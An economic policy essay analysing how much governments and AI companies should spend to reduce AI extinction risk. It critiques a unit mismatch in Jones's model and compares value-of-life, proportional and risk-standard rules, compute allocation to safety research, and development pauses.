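Shulman and Thornley ask whether one programme is worth its price. Jones asks how large the programme should be, which requires an assumption about how risk falls as spending rises. His assumption is the curve

*d*(*x*) = (1 − *f*) × *d*₀ + *f* × *d*₀ × *e*^(−*aNx*)

Here *d*₀ is the probability of extinction if nobody spends anything, *f* is the share of that risk that spending can remove, *x* is what each person spends and *N* is the number of people. The constant *a* measures how effective the spending is. As spending grows without limit, the risk falls towards (1 − *f*) × *d*₀.

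During the dangerous period of *T* years, people choose what share of their income to give up. They consume less but are more likely to live out the rest of their lives.

| Quantity | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no spending (*d*₀) | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Removable share (*f*) | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Part of the removable risk that one full year of GDP would eliminate | 50% | 0 to 99% |
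| Length of the dangerous period (*T*) | 10 years | 5 to 20 years |
| Value of a person's remaining life | 10 million dollars, or 180 years of consumption | 5 to 15 million dollars |

The third row fixes the constant *a*. In the baseline, a country that spent an entire year's GDP on AI safety would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Nobody has data on this effect, and Jones doesn't claim to, so he allows for the uncertainty with the wide ranges in the last column.

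In the baseline, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP in each of the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If only a fifth of the risk is removable, the best budget is 5.9%. If the danger is 20 years away, it is 10.2%, because the spending is spread over more years. More effective spending can also lower the best budget, because less money is needed. It falls to 12.5% if spending a year's GDP would eliminate 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%. Counting one future generation, equal in number to the people alive now, raises the baseline budget to 29.5%.

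Jones then drew 10 million combinations of values at random from the ranges in the table. The best budgets averaged 8.1% of GDP. The best budget was zero in 33% of the combinations, typically because the risk was small and the money did little to reduce it. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of them, which is the basis for the paper's main conclusion that spending 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases.

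### The baseline in dollars

Checking the baseline in dollars gives a very different answer. The check is not Jones's, and neither of the economists who discussed his paper, Judith Chevalier and Danial Lashkari, raises the problem.

Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs 1.58 years of income. In the model, income equals consumption before any safety spending, and Jones puts US consumption at about 56,000 dollars per person a year, so the cost is about 88,000 dollars per person. The spending lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points. Jones values a life at 7.5 million dollars by the time the danger arrives, because a typical 40-year-old would then have 30 years left instead of 40, so the reduction is worth about 25,000 dollars per person. People would be paying three and a half times what the added safety is worth to them.

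Removing all of the removable risk, which is half a percentage point, would be worth only 37,500 dollars, and the recommended budget is more than twice that.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures spending as a share of income over the whole ten-year period, so one year's GDP counts as 0.1. But he measures the value of life as 180 single years of consumption. Comparing the two directly counts each of those years as a decade, which has the same effect as using a VSL of 100 million dollars.

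The mismatch is visible in the shortcut that Jones offers to explain the result. He approximates the best budget as the value of removing all the removable risk, minus a term for how hard the risk is to remove:

0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40

The 0.60 is a share of one year's GDP, while the 0.20 is a share of income over the whole decade. As a share of the decade's income, the 0.60 becomes 0.06, so the difference is negative and the best budget is zero.

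The full equation confirms this. With Jones's assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses value, the best budget solves

*e*^(*aNx*) = *aN* × *f* × *d*₀ × *V* × (1 − *x*)²

where *V* is the discounted value of remaining life and *aN* is about 6.93 in the baseline. With *V* = 122, which is Jones's value in single years, the solution is 15.8%. The same procedure reproduces all twelve results in his table of variations to the first decimal place, so the mismatch appears to be in the computation and not only in the explanation. With *V* = 12.2, the same value in ten-year units, the right-hand side at zero spending is 0.42. The left-hand side is 1. The first dollar therefore buys only 42 cents' worth of safety, and later dollars buy less.

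In consistent units, the baseline budget is zero. Spending is worthwhile only when the risk exceeds about 2.4% over the decade, and the best budget reaches 15.8% when the risk is 10%. Ten of the eleven variations also give zero. The exception, which includes a future generation, gives 4.9% instead of 29.5%.

In the simulations, by a rough calculation, the best budget becomes zero in about 85% of the combinations instead of 33%, and the average best budget is well under 1% of GDP. That average is a poor guide in any case, because a government has to choose one budget before it knows which combination describes the world. Averaged over all the combinations, the first dollar buys about 52 cents' worth of safety, so the best single budget would be zero.

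The mismatch is in the March 2025 working paper, and the later versions show no sign of a correction. In slides from August 2025, Jones uses the same calibration and 0.60 − 0.20. In the abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), he repeats that at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school in January, still reported an average of slightly more than 8% of GDP and no spending in about a third of the simulations. If the chapter's calculation puts life and spending in the same units, the objection applies only to the other versions. A reader can test this by checking whether the chapter divides the 180 by the length of the period.

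Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, came close to the issue. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (Lashkari), he writes Jones's condition in dollars. With a VSL of 10 million dollars, people should keep spending until an extra dollar per person cuts each person's risk by only 1 in 10 million. He gives the baseline budget as 16% of 86,000 dollars, or about 13,800 dollars, which is one year's payment. That would be a bargain for a cut of 0.33 percentage points, but on Jones's curve people must make the payment ten times to get that cut.

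This removes the main published argument that the *best* budget is close to the ceiling of $100,000 per person for a 1% risk. The ceiling itself is unaffected because it was in dollars from the start.

### How much the first dollars achieve

The corrected model's curve describes small budgets poorly, so the model is not a case for spending nothing. Jones set the curve by asking what spending a full year's GDP, about 31 trillion dollars in the United States, would achieve. An exponential curve through that point makes the first dollar only twice as effective as the dollar spent after 31 trillion. Early returns are almost certainly steeper than that in a field that now has a few hundred million dollars a year and has not yet tried many obvious experiments.

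Shulman and Thornley's 400 billion dollars is about 1.3% of a year's US GDP. On Jones's baseline curve, spending that much would cut the risk by about 0.0045 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume a cut of at least 0.1 points, which is 22 times as much, for a mixture of dangers that includes some with well-understood remedies. Neither figure is based on measurements. Both papers seem to conclude that current spending is far too low, but Shulman and Thornley get there by assuming that spending reduces risk effectively, and Jones, in effect, by counting each life ten times.

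In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), slides for a Stanford reunion in May, Jones makes a more modest claim. He still uses 5% of GDP a year over two decades to give the intuition, and notes that this figure ignores how effective the spending is. But he then says that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion a year, is "easy to justify".

Ten years at that rate would cost about 2,900 dollars per American. At 7.5 million dollars a life, the spending breaks even if it cuts the risk by 0.04 percentage points, or 4% of a 1% risk. On Jones's curve, it would cut the risk by a little over a quarter of that amount. The claim therefore holds only if early spending works about four times as well as his baseline assumes, which is plausible, though "easy" is too strong. Doing the work faster also costs more, as it does with dikes.

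A smaller budget passes the test much more easily. Spending a billion dollars costs each American about three dollars and breaks even if it cuts the risk by 0.00004 percentage points, or 1 in 2.5 million. The rule supports a large increase from today's spending on almost any assumptions that take the risk seriously. How large the increase should be depends on how fast the returns fall, which nobody has measured.

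Some of the most effective measures may not involve spending. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing AI risk also affect how fast companies develop AI. If a measure slows development, prosperity arrives later, and a curve that relates risk to money spent leaves out that loss.

### Large risks and poorer countries

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) from small risks, using the extra pay for dangerous jobs or surveys that ask what people would pay to avoid a risk of around 1 in 10,000. Multiplying the VSL by a risk of 1% or 10% assumes that people would pay a hundred or a thousand times as much to avoid it, which at some point they can't afford.

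Jones's earlier model shows where the multiplication starts to fail. Suppose a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, and relative risk aversion is 2. A person who would give up a share *s* of consumption for the rest of their life to remove a one-time risk of death *p* would accept

*s* = 6*p* / (1 + 6*p*)

Plain multiplication gives 6*p*. For a 1% risk, the formula gives 5.7% of consumption and multiplication gives 6%. For a 10% risk, they give 37.5% and 60%. For a 50% risk, the formula gives 75%, while multiplication gives three times everything people consume. The difference therefore barely affects the 100,000-dollar figure for a 1% risk, but that figure shouldn't be scaled up to the higher estimates of AI risk.

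Extinction risk also makes people more impatient. A benefit that arrives in 30 years is worth less to someone who may not be alive then, so a constant yearly risk has the same effect as adding that risk to the discount rate. With a discount rate of 1% a year, 30 remaining years of life are worth about 26 years today. If there is also a 1% chance of extinction each year, they are worth about 23. If that chance is 10%, they are worth about 9.

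Surviving any one year is worth less if the danger continues afterwards. Continuing danger also favours measures that reduce the risk permanently over those that only postpone it, and discourages investments that take decades to pay off. Jones avoids this complication by assuming that the danger comes once and then passes.

The case for spending remains despite this effect. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare welfare across different AI scenarios and conclude that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large investments in safety research. In some of their cases, people would prefer not to develop transformative AI at all.

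Another doubt is whether a society values avoiding extinction at the sum of what its members would pay to avoid their own deaths. Chevalier, an economist at Yale, tests this in *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) by looking at asteroids, which can also kill everyone. She puts the average American's risk of being killed by an asteroid at about 2.4 in a million a year and guesses that NASA's asteroid programme has halved it. Over ten years, that saves about 4,000 expected lives among 340 million people. The programme cost at most 3 billion dollars, so the government paid at most about 0.75 million dollars per expected life, a tenth of Jones's figure.

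The comparison doesn't establish that people value avoiding extinction at a tenth of the usual price. About 40% of the risk in the calculation comes from smaller asteroids that would destroy a city or region, not cause extinction. The price per life may also be low only because the first steps were cheap. NASA had one successful test of deflecting an asteroid, and saving the next life could cost much more, which Chevalier acknowledges would raise the implied value. She also cites a survey in which only 9% of Americans thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence, so indifference is an unlikely explanation for the low figure. The figure is better evidence of what governments spend than of what their citizens would pay.

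Governments also have a reason to spend less than the total benefit justifies, because a country that deflects an asteroid or finds a way to control AI pays alone but protects everyone. In Shulman and Thornley's example, a measure costs 1 trillion dollars and cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, it is worth only 646 billion dollars to the United States, so a government that counted only American lives would reject it, but a coalition that shared the cost should accept it. Chevalier expects the problem to be worse for AI than for asteroids. Other countries can leave the research to the richest ones, and some might speed up their AI companies if the United States slowed its own.

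Including other countries requires putting a value on their citizens' lives. The VSL rises with income, because richer people can pay more for safety. According to Chevalier, European estimates are about half the American ones, in line with Europe's lower GDP per head. The studies Lashkari cites imply that when income rises by 1%, the VSL rises by 0.5% to 1%.

In a country with a GDP of 14,000 dollars a head, about a sixth of the American level, the VSL is about 1.6 million dollars if it rises in step with income. Removing a 1% risk of death is then worth 16,000 dollars a person, or 1.2 years of income, the same share as in the United States. If the VSL rises only half as fast as income, it is about 4 million dollars, and removing the risk is worth nearly three years of income. In that case, people in poorer countries would be willing to give up a larger share of their income than Americans,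 though a smaller sum.

These figures measure what people can afford to give up, and they don't imply that an American's death is worse than a Kenyan's. With most safety policies, a government that used national VSLs to decide whom to protect would protect the rich first. An AI safety programme that works protects everyone at once, so the national figures are needed only to decide who pays how much.

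The rule also leaves out catastrophes that people survive. Lashkari lists mass unemployment and the concentration of political power among outcomes that might count as existential without killing anyone. Anyone who applies the VSL to risk estimates that include a permanent loss of control has to remove that part first or value it separately.

This calculation also leaves out future generations unless someone adds them, as Jones does in one variation. Shulman and Thornley think governments should leave them out. If the loss of all future people counts as an overwhelming moral loss, then almost any sacrifice by the present generation is justified for a tiny cut in the risk, including deep cuts to pensions and medical care. They argue that no democratic government could keep such a policy, whereas a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk by almost as much and be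 acceptable to most voters. Because their argument is about what is politically possible, someone who gives future people full weight will still regard the 100,000 dollars as far too low.

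## The cost of bringing AI risk down to the standard

The proportional rule starts from a price and the value-of-lives rule from a benefit, while the meet-the-standard rule starts from the level of risk a government will tolerate. The government sets that level and spends whatever is needed to reach it. Dutch dike managers work this way. Engineers calculate how high and wide a dike must be to meet its legal flood probability, and that design determines the cost.

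Engineers can do this because they have a curve, though it may be wrong by a factor of several, that links the size of a dike to the chance of a flood. Nobody has such a curve for AI. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of rules for slowing AI development, notes that nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of safety research removes. Any estimate of the cost therefore depends on an assumed curve.

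### Years of GDP on Jones's curve

A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 adds up to about 0.1% over a decade. On the curve that Jones assumes, spending one year's GDP on AI safety halves the removable risk. Suppose for now that all of the risk is removable. A risk of 1% falls to 0.5% after one year's GDP, 0.25% after two and 0.125% after three, and it reaches 0.1% about a third of the way through the fourth. The number of years of GDP is

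*n* = log₂(*d*₀ / *t*)

where *d*₀ is the risk with no spending and *t* is the target. The logarithm counts how many times the risk has to halve.

| Risk per decade with no spending | Years of GDP to reach 0.1% a decade | Years of GDP to reach 0.01% a decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 5% | 5.6 | 9.0 |
| 10% | 6.6 | 10.0 |

The last column corresponds to 1 in 100,000 a year, which is the Dutch limit on a person's risk of drowning and the closer match for extinction. A target ten times stricter always adds 3.3 years of GDP to the cost, and so does a starting risk ten times higher. Someone who thinks the risk is 10% would therefore pay only twice as much to reach 0.1% as someone who thinks it is 1%.

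For the United States, 3.3 years of GDP is about 100 trillion dollars, or a third of GDP every year for a decade. Starting from a 10% risk, the share would be two thirds. By comparison, the country briefly spent around 40% of its GDP on the war at the peak of the Second World War.

The halving is a guess, and Jones varies it widely. If spending a year's GDP removed only 20% of the removable risk, getting from 1% to 0.1% would take more than ten years of GDP. If it removed 99%, the top of his range, half a year's GDP would be enough.

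### When no sum is enough

The formula is more complicated if spending can remove only a share *f* of the risk:

*n* = log₂( *f* × *d*₀ / (*t* − (1 − *f*) × *d*₀) )

The term (1 − *f*) × *d*₀ is the risk that remains however much a country spends. If it is as large as the target, the formula has no solution. The standard is therefore reachable only if

*f* > 1 − *t* / *d*₀

To meet a target of 0.1% a decade, it must be possible to remove more than 90% of the risk if it starts at 1%, more than 98% if it starts at 5%, and more than 99% if it starts at 10%. For the stricter target of 0.01%, these shares rise to more than 99%, 99.8% and 99.9%.

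In Jones's baseline, spending can remove almost half of a 1% risk, but no more. Even a country that spent its whole GDP for a century would be left with a risk of at least 0.5%, which is five times the looser standard.

The cost also rises steeply as the target gets closer to the lowest risk that spending can achieve. Cutting a 1% risk to 0.1% costs 3.3 years of GDP if spending can remove all of the risk, 4.2 if it can remove at most 95%, and 6.5 if it can remove at most 91%.

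In a short calculation with the ranges from Jones's simulations, unlimited spending leaves the risk below 0.1% in only about a fifth of the combinations of values, and in a quarter of those the risk was below 0.1% to begin with. The budgets Jones recommends, which are too high because of the mismatch of units, all leave a risk of at least 0.39%.

This condition matters more than the price, because if too little of the risk can be removed, no amount of spending will meet the standard, whereas a wrong price only changes the amount needed. It is also harder to satisfy than it may look. Jones describes two dangers: people using AI to design something like a deadly virus, and a superintelligent system that nobody controls. A perfect method of controlling AI systems would do little to prevent the first. If deliberate misuse made up a fifth of a 1% risk, and safety spending couldn't reduce it, the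 standard would be out of reach. The same applies to risk from companies in countries that don't take part.

Given several decades, it may be true that no part of AI risk is beyond reach and that enough money would buy defences against misuse as well. The share of the risk that can be removed would then depend on the time available as well as the amount spent.

### Stretching a price per point of risk

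A second estimate of the cost can be based on Shulman and Thornley's 400-billion-dollar programme. They cautiously assume it would remove 0.1 percentage points of risk over a decade. They put the total risk at 1.85% a decade, so reaching the standard of 0.1% a decade means removing 1.75 points. At a constant price per point, that would cost 17.5 times 400 billion, or 7 trillion dollars. If the programme instead removed 0.5 points, their better estimate, the cost would be 1.4 trillion.

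Shulman and Thornley do not extrapolate in this way, and there are good reasons not to. The 1.85% combines nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, and most of the money goes to pandemics, so the price is a poor guide to the cost of reducing AI risk. The programme also consists of particular measures, such as a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens, and a country that already has one would gain nothing by building sixteen more.

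The next measures would cost more. Shulman and Thornley expect voters to reject some of them, such as paying researchers large salaries to stop working on dangerous technologies, or building sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilization.

A slightly more careful version assumes that each 400 billion dollars removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. The cost is then 21 trillion dollars under the cautious estimate and 3.7 trillion under the better one. If all the risk is removable, Jones's curve gives about 130 trillion for the same reduction. The lowest and highest of these answers differ by a factor of more than 90, and no evidence favours one over another.

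### Safety research as a use of compute

Money may be the wrong unit for measuring what AI companies spend on safety, because much of their work depends on compute, the specialized chips and data centres that train and run AI systems. Compute used for safety research cannot also serve customers or train a stronger model.

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built models of that choice. In them, the monthly rate of catastrophe is

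λ = (*h* + *k* × *v*) × *e*^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the danger of using the current system for a month, *k* is the danger of each step to a stronger system, *v* is the speed of progress, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Each addition of 0.69 to *S* halves the risk, which gives the same logarithm as in Jones's curve. But knowledge builds up over months, and extra compute speeds this up only to a limited extent. Putting all compute into safety research, instead of the usual 5%, makes learning about 2.7 times as fast.

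The numbers come from the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which 18 months of development at full speed has a 75% chance of catastrophe and careful regulation cuts this to about 40%. Gan interprets the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the start, which implies that a month of ordinary safety work reduces all later risk by 8.3%. Everything that follows depends on that interpretation. Gan describes the numbers as judgments rather than estimates.

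Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks what a company could achieve by taking compute from its customers instead of slowing down. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. The best plan puts more than a third of compute into safety at first and returns to 5% by the halfway point in capability. Early safety work is best because its results protect every later system, and because customers lose less while the AI is still weak.

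This cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the starting risk is 25%, it falls to 14%, and if it is 5%, to 2.6%. In each case the extra work achieves about one halving. Getting from 75% to 0.1% would take more than ten. In the most demanding plan Gan tests, customers lose 69% of their services and research slows. That plan lowers the risk to 14.5% at best, a little over three halvings.

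Both models also assume that the danger ends after the 18 months (or the slowed version). In a variant where the danger continues, a fixed plan on the smaller budget leaves a risk above 99%. A yearly standard would apply for as long as the systems exist, so this assumption makes every result too optimistic.

### Promising a limit without knowing what research can do

A government that adopts a standard promises to keep the risk below a limit. Gan shows that the government cannot promise this and also limit delay unless it can rule out that safety research is very unproductive.

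Gan's limit is 4.9% a month for three companies together, close to the AI Futures Project's example of 1% a month each. Without any safety knowledge, the final system's risk would be 57 times the limit, so the companies need to halve the risk 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if every chip is used for safety research, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The scenario allows 30 months, 18 at full speed and 12 of delay.

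The promise is feasible on those figures. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, it would take longer than 30 months, and no plan could stay within both limits. Slowing down, pausing or reordering the work would not help, because the companies would still have to produce the knowledge and are already doing so as fast as they can.

One plan does stay within both limits if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. The company spends a year on safety research alone, then repeats the original path of development. Compute has quadrupled by then, so development needs only an eighth of it and the rest can go to safety research. This leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Customers get nothing for two and a half years and lose 13% of the value of five years of service. If productivity is as high as assumed, the company can use a plan with 7.5 months of initial research,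 and customers lose only 4.1%.

The one-in-ten-thousand-year standard is far stricter than Gan's limit. Under the same equations, the final system would need about 18 halvings to meet the standard, and the minimum time would rise from 17 months to about 54. The first system in the scenario has a risk of about 0.24% a month, which over a year is some 280 times the standard, so much of the safety work would have to be done before anyone built it.

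### A minimum share of compute for safety

The AI Futures Project has proposed a rule that sets how much effort companies must put into safety without setting a limit on risk. Companies would have to use at least 25% of their compute for safety research and at least 70% for serving outside customers, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable. The required safety share would start near 5% and rise as regulators learned how to run the scheme.

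Safety research is hard to tell from capability research, since much work is both. The AI Futures Project would avoid the question by requiring companies to publish the code and results, with a few exceptions. A company that used this compute to make its systems more capable would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The group concedes that companies may keep their most advanced methods out of research they have to publish, which may make the research less relevant.

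In dollars, this minimum is small compared with the sums from Jones's curve. Gan cites Anthropic's registration statement, which puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at 5.56 billion dollars in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, a quarter of the spending would be about 5.6 billion dollars a year. This would still be a large change for the company. By Anthropic's rough count for one week of 2026, safety work took about 6% of its research compute, so the minimum would be at least four times as much.

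The cost also depends on whether the compute for safety work comes from customers or research. Gan finds that it should usually come from customers when research takes about half of all compute, but that slowing research costs less once research takes more than about 64%. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users, so the research share could be lower, but it suggests that slowing development may be the least expensive way to free up compute for safety work.

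Nobody currently requires any of this. The accord that six American AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 covers internal controls and outside auditors but, as Gan notes, does not set a share of compute for safety.

### Refusing and delaying

Engineering regulators accept that some plants can't meet their limit at any price, and they refuse those plants a licence or shut them down. In November 2024 Japan's nuclear regulator refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because its operator could not rule out an active fault beneath it, which no amount of spending could have moved.

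Wolf Creek Dam in Kentucky is a milder example. In 2007 the Army Corps of Engineers found that water was undermining the dam, so it lowered the lake and kept it low for about six years during repairs that cost roughly $600 million. The region lost some electricity and recreation until the dam was safe enough to return to full operation.

British practice is similar for risks above 1 in 10,000 a year. The Health and Safety Executive's guidance rules out an activity that risky unless the operator reduces the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue. An AI risk of 0.1% a year is ten times that limit. If spending cannot reduce it in time, the standard implies that companies should wait, and the cost of complying then comes from the delay.

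The time needed can be calculated from Gan's equations, though Gan does not do so. Suppose companies stop developing stronger systems at the start of the 18 months, move the freed compute into safety research, and keep serving customers as before. Bringing the total risk down to 0.1% then takes about 13 months of waiting if the starting risk is 1%, 25 months if it is 5%, and 42 months if it is 10%. The last wait is so long because the risk from systems already in use during the pause nearly reaches 0.1% on its own.

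Pausing AI development leaves existing systems running, whereas shutting down a reactor stops the chain reaction, though the fuel still needs cooling. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the danger, because people are exposed to each system for longer. In that case, Gan calculates that limits on compute like those of the AI Futures Project would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

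The effect of a pause therefore depends heavily on what companies do during it. The AI Futures Project's simplest option, which it treats as a stopgap because it is the easiest to enforce, would put all compute into serving customers. In Gan's model, safety knowledge would then grow at half the normal speed, whereas it would grow at more than twice the normal speed if the compute freed by the pause went to safety research.

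In the same scenario, a pause that starts after month 16.7 of the 18 raises the risk, even if the freed compute goes to safety research. By then the system in use is so dangerous that continuing to use it during the pause adds more risk than the research can remove.

### What delay costs, and when the cost is too high

Jones's 2024 analysis of the trade-off between growth and extinction roughly implies that postponing AI by a year is worth it only if the delay cuts extinction risk by at least 1.7 percentage points when AI adds 10% a year to growth, or 0.17 points when it adds 1%.

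With the faster growth and a starting risk of 10%, the first 12 months of the pause lower the risk to about 1.2% in Gan's equations. That cut of 8.8 points is about five times the loss from the delay. Reaching 0.1% takes another 30 months and removes only 1.1 points more, while the loss from those 30 months of delay is equivalent to about 4.2 points. Under the value-of-lives rule, the pause should last at most about a year and a half. The meet-the-standard rule would extend it by two years.

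British safety law has a test for spending that lies between these two positions. It comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when an unsupported stretch of roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avoid it, and may stop only when the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. An operator therefore has to keep spending well past the point where the cost exceeds the benefit, which is where an ordinary cost-benefit test would let it stop.

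The Health and Safety Executive has never fixed how far a safety measure's costs must exceed its benefits before an operator can reject it. Its guidance mentions figures from the Sizewell B inquiry in the 1980s, which put the limit at about twice the benefit for small risks to the public and about ten times for large ones. The last 30 months of the pause cost about four times what they save, which is below the limit for large risks, so an operator facing such a risk could not use the test to avoid them.

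The same test can be applied to spending. On Jones's curve, with all the risk removable and a life valued at $10 million, another dollar of spending already brings less than a dollar of benefit when the risk is 1% a decade, so the value-of-lives rule recommends spending nothing. With a factor of ten, a country would have to keep spending until the risk fell to about 0.12%, which is close to the standard and would cost about three years of GDP. The judges in 1949 were considering timber supports in a coal mine, and it is hard to believe that any court would call a sacrifice of that size reasonably practicable.

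The test also applies only to risks between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 a year, a range that includes the superforecasters' estimate for AI. Above 1 in 10,000, an operator can't cite cost as a reason not to reduce the risk, and the activity is allowed only for "exceptional reasons."

Competition between countries is the most likely such reason. The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would catch up after about a year if American companies stopped, so Gan allows at most 12 months of delay. Only the pause needed to bring a 1% risk down to the standard, at 13 months, comes close to that limit. Gan concludes that if no plan can meet both the risk standard and the delay limit, a government has to relax one of them, improve the safety research, or have companies aim for a less dangerous final system. Dam and reactor regulators seldom face this choice, because closing a reactor in one country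 doesn't make a neighbouring country's reactor more dangerous.

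## How the implied spending changes with the risk estimate

Published estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe range from about 0.05% a decade, the superforecasters' median, to 10% or more. The table applies the three rules to five risks across that range. Each cell gives a total budget in years of US GDP, then the share of GDP the country would have to spend each year for ten years.

| Risk per decade with no spending | Proportional rule, one programme protects everyone | Proportional rule, fixed price per person | Value-of-lives limit | Cost of meeting the standard |
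|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.014 (0.14%) | 0.5 (5%) | 1.1 (11%) | 3.3 (33%) |
| 5% | 0.08 (0.8%) | 2.9 (29%) | 5.8 (58%) | 5.6 (56%) |
| 10% | 0.15 (1.5%) | 5.8 (58%) | 11.6 (116%) | 6.6 (66%) |

In every column, the spending cuts the risk to 0.1% a decade, which is 1 in 10,000 a year. The calculation assumes that money can remove all of the risk, that a statistical life is worth 10 million dollars with no discount for later years, and that US GDP is 85,000 dollars a person. The last column also uses Jones's baseline assumption that spending a year's GDP halves the risk.

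The two proportional columns use the two ways of pricing Dutch dike work. Pricing it per person gives about 5 million dollars per expected death avoided. Pricing it per programme gives a figure about 38 times lower, because the same spending would protect 340 million Americans instead of 9 million Dutch people.

The value-of-lives limit and both versions of the proportional rule rise linearly with the risk removed. Each percentage point removed adds about 1.2 years of GDP to the value-of-lives limit. The cost of meeting the standard rises only with the logarithm of the risk, by 3.3 years of GDP for each tenfold increase.

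An error in the risk estimate therefore affects some rules more than others. Overestimating a 5% risk as 10% doubles the value-of-lives limit but adds only 18% to the cost of meeting the standard. Near the standard, the cost of meeting it is more sensitive to error than the value-of-lives limit. Overestimating a 0.1% risk as 0.2% would commit the country to spending a year's GDP on a risk that already meets the standard, while the value-of-lives limit would rise from zero to only 0.12 years of GDP.

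### Cut-off risks

In the first two rows, the proportional and meet-the-standard rules give zero because of how the standard is defined. The value-of-lives rule gives zero only because the table leaves out risk below 0.1%, a cutoff that isn't part of the rule. Removing a risk of 0.05% would be worth 5,000 dollars a person, or 1.7 trillion dollars for the United States, so a programme that could do it for less would be justified under that rule.

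At the stricter level of 1 in 100,000 a year, the cut-off falls to 0.01% a decade, and every estimate in the table exceeds it. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.05%, meeting the standard would then cost 2.3 years of GDP, although the lives saved are worth about 0.05 years. For the three higher risks, the stricter standard adds 3.3 years to the cost and almost nothing to the value of the lives saved. Under the superforecasters' estimate, the choice between the two Dutch standards therefore determines whether the implied spending is zero or more than two years of GDP.

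The value of the lives exceeds the cost of meeting the standard once the risk is above about 4.9% a decade. At 1%, meeting the standard costs three times what the lives are worth, and at 10% the lives are worth nearly twice the cost. Under the stricter standard, the value exceeds the cost once the risk is above about 8.2%.

Even at 10%, however, the value-of-lives rule would not justify reducing the risk all the way to the standard. Each halving of the risk costs one year of GDP. The first removes five percentage points, which is worth 5.9 years of GDP, but the last, from 0.2% to 0.1%, is worth only 0.12 years. On this curve, spending should stop when the risk has fallen to about 1.2% a decade, twelve times the standard, and a country that starts below that level should spend nothing.

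Jones's model gives similar answers when all the risk is removable and the value of life is in the same units as the spending. The best budget is zero at a risk of 1%, about 16% of GDP a year at 5%, and about 23% at 10%. These budgets are lower than the ones in the table, partly because people give up more and more valuable consumption as spending grows. (Nobody can spend 116% of income every year for a decade.)

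In computer security, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed in 2002 that the best budget never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss, under broad assumptions about how spending reduces the chance of a breach. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this result to controls on AI agents and adds that the best budget is often far lower, because the last weaknesses are the most expensive to remove. The 37% limit would cap spending at about 0.4, 2.2 and 4.3 years of GDP for risks of 1%, 5% and 10%. Jones's curve has the same limit and reaches it at a starting risk of about 3.3%.

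The 37% limit depends on early spending doing some good. If safety research achieved nothing until it reached some critical size and then solved the problem, the best budget could be almost as large as the whole expected loss.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner derive much larger sums from a small risk. A planner who faces a risk of around 1%, based on the AI researcher Yann LeCun's low estimates, would still give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever. The planner would accept a one-off extinction risk at the moment of an AI takeover only if it were below 0.28%. The sum is so large because they assume that it eliminates the risk and secures a future of great abundance. It is therefore also an upper limit, and it does not account for how much safety a given sum would actually buy.

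Cheap, concrete measures have the lowest cut-off. On their most pessimistic assumptions, Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion programme breaks even if it removes about 0.06 percentage points of risk over the decade, which is 3% of the 1.85% total risk they estimate from AI, pandemics and nuclear war. If the true total were ten times lower, the programme would have to remove about a third of it to break even, and if the total were below 0.06%, the programme could not break even.

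### How much the other inputs matter

The next table starts from a risk of 1% a decade and changes one input at a time. Most of the ranges come from Jones's simulations. All budgets are totals, measured in years of US GDP.

| Input | Range | Value-of-lives limit | Cost of meeting the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | – | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Risk per decade | 0.05% to 10% | 0 to 11.6 | 0 to 6.6 |
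| Removable share | 20% to 100% | 0.2 to 1.1 | Out of reach at 90% or less, 3.3 at 100% |
| Share of the risk that a year's GDP removes | 20% to 99% | 1.1 throughout | 10.3 down to 0.5 |
| Value of a statistical life | 5 to 15 million dollars | 0.5 to 1.6 | 3.3 throughout |
| Period over which the 1% risk falls | 5 to 20 years | 1.1 to 0.9 | 4.3 to 2.3 |

The risk estimate has by far the largest effect on the value-of-lives limit, followed by the removable share and then the value of a statistical life. Economists disagree about whether a life is worth 5 or 15 million dollars, which changes the limit threefold, but forecasters' risk estimates differ by a factor of 200.

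The risk estimate is the third most important factor in the cost of meeting the standard. The most important is the share of the risk that can be removed, because it determines whether any budget is enough. The second is the effect of spending a year's GDP, which changes the cost by almost ten years of GDP, compared with 6.6 for the risk estimate.

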